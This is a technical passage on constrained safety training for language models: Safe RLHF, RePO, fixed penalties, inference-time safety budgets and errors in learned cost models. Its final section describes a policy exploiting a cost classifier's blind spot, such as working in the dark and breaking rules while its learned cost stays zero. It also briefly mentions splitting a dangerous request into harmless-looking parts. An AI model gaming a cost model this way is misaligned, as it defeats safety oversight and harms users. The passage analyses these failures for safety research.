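Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin, and used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit.

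Researchers put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of training. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still provoked harmful answers and added them to the training data. The share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. These results reflect the new prompts and labels in each round as well as the Lagrange multiplier.

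Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the multiplier still gave larger improvements, as judged by GPT-4.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same scheme to models that also process images. It estimates the expected cost with a moving average of the cost model's output and divides the training objective by $1+\lambda$, as Stooke and colleagues did for robots.

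### When safe answers offset harmful ones

A limit on the average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones, which Peng and colleagues call *safety compensation*. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit, even though the cost model's formula gives the second response a 99.3% probability of being harmful.

The offset is especially large because a cost is a score with no lower bound. Responses with costs of −10 and −20 both have almost no chance of being harmful, but the second lowers the average more. Averaging the probabilities of harm instead of the costs would prevent most of this. The two responses in the example average a 50% chance of harm, which would exceed any sensible limit.

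Peng and colleagues' remedy, *rectified policy optimisation* (RePO), counts only costs above zero. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(0,\ C(x,y))\bigr],$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, minus a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Safe responses train only for helpfulness, and unsafe ones also receive a penalty. The weight $\lambda$ grows with the average excess and never falls, like a Lagrange multiplier with a budget of zero. In practice the researchers cap it.

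They first tried both kinds of limit on a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses, but training with the average limit didn't. They then compared complete training runs on two models, using the cost model and GPT-4 as judges.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
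|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

After Safe RLHF, Llama's average cost was almost 7 below the limit, yet 23% of its responses were above it. RePO produced fewer unsafe responses than Safe RLHF on both models and was more helpful, according to the reward model's scores. The Alpaca comparison used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released, so other training details may account for part of the difference.

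*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for a fixed penalty on cost above the limit in place of a changing multiplier, and considers it brittle to enforce the limit on every response. In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, every fixed weight did worse than the multiplier, but those weights applied to the whole cost. At a weight of 1, a refusal with a cost of −10 therefore scores 10 points more than an equally helpful answer with a cost of 0, whereas a penalty on the excess would score the two equally. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a fixed penalty on the excess would have performed.

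Strict enforcement depends heavily on the boundary. If a response gains 3 points of reward by exceeding the limit by 0.01, a penalty on the excess needs a weight above 300 to prevent it. At a cost of 0.01, the cost model's estimated probability of harm is barely above 50%, so the largest weights are needed where the model's estimates are least certain.

Other successors change the constraint or the training method. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

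### Safety budgets while the model is writing

A designer can also leave the language model unchanged and steer it while it writes. InferenceGuard, the method in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), tracks a safety budget during generation, much as the courier would keep count of its incidents. It kept 91.04% of responses within the budget with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-v3-7B, the model produced by the third round of Safe RLHF.

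About 9% of Alpaca's responses still went over budget, although "almost surely" in the title means with probability 1. With both models, InferenceGuard had a higher safety rate than methods that choose among several candidate responses or adjust the model's output during generation. The model with the perfect score had already gone through safety training, so InferenceGuard and safety training can work together.

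*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also keeps the model frozen. It estimates a multiplier on a small set of calibration examples and uses that multiplier to trade reward against cost during generation. This takes much less compute than retraining, but a multiplier that suits the calibration prompts may be wrong for others.

Safe RLHF judges one answer at a time. If a user asks for dangerous instructions in five harmless-looking parts, every answer might have a negative cost even though the conversation as a whole is harmful. The model's state contains the full conversation, so the necessary information is available, but the cost model would have to learn from labels on whole conversations.

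### Errors in the learned cost

All of these methods satisfy the learned cost, which can be wrong. Suppose a network classifies the courier's days from camera footage and can't detect incidents in the dark. While the owner was collecting data, the courier always took the shortcut, and 10% of the days were dark. The network misses the dark days with two incidents, which are 2.5% of all days, so it is 97.5% accurate, about as accurate as the classifiers that Low and Kumar trained in 2024.

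If the courier's state includes incidents and darkness, it learns to follow "shortcut until incident" in daylight and to take every shortcut in the dark. It earns 1.55 points a day and breaks the real rule on 2.5% of days, while its learned cost is zero. If it can also choose its working hours, it will always work in the dark, earn 2 points a day and break the rule on 25% of days, still at a learned cost of zero. A Lagrange multiplier therefore does not rise, and a larger fixed penalty changes nothing, because it multiplies a cost of zero. The classifier's accuracy on the original data did not reveal this problem, because the courier has moved to kinds of days that were rare in that data.

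Learned costs can be inaccurate. Safe RLHF's cost model distinguished safe responses from harmful ones with 95.6% accuracy in the first round but only 84.5% in the second, when the data began to include red-teaming prompts. In RePO's tests, the cost model used to train Alpaca classified 96% of Alpaca's responses as safe, while GPT-4 classified 72% as safe.

Part of that last gap comes from the test itself. GPT-4 judged partly different prompts, and even before training it rated 20 percentage points fewer of Alpaca's responses as safe than the cost model did. The gap was 39 points after Safe RLHF and 24 after RePO. It would grow during training if the model learned to produce responses that the cost model wrongly rates as safe, but the different prompts prevent a firm conclusion.

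A cost model's error rate doesn't translate directly into violations, though. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF misclassified 14% of test responses, but crowdworkers found only 2.45% of the final language model's responses harmful. Errors matter most in the situations the trained policy reaches. A language model that mostly gives clearly harmless answers avoids the borderline cases that its cost model often misjudges, while the courier that works at night goes straight to such cases.

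Fresh labels on the current policy's runs, as in TraCeS, can reveal an error in the network after the policy has begun to exploit it, but only if the person labelling can see what the network missed. If the owner watches the same dark footage, the new labels will contain the same mistake. People also disagree about what is safe. In the Safe RLHF data, crowdworkers' judgements of harmlessness agreed only 66.5% of the time, so even a cost model that predicted its labels perfectly would enforce some judgements that another person would have reversed.
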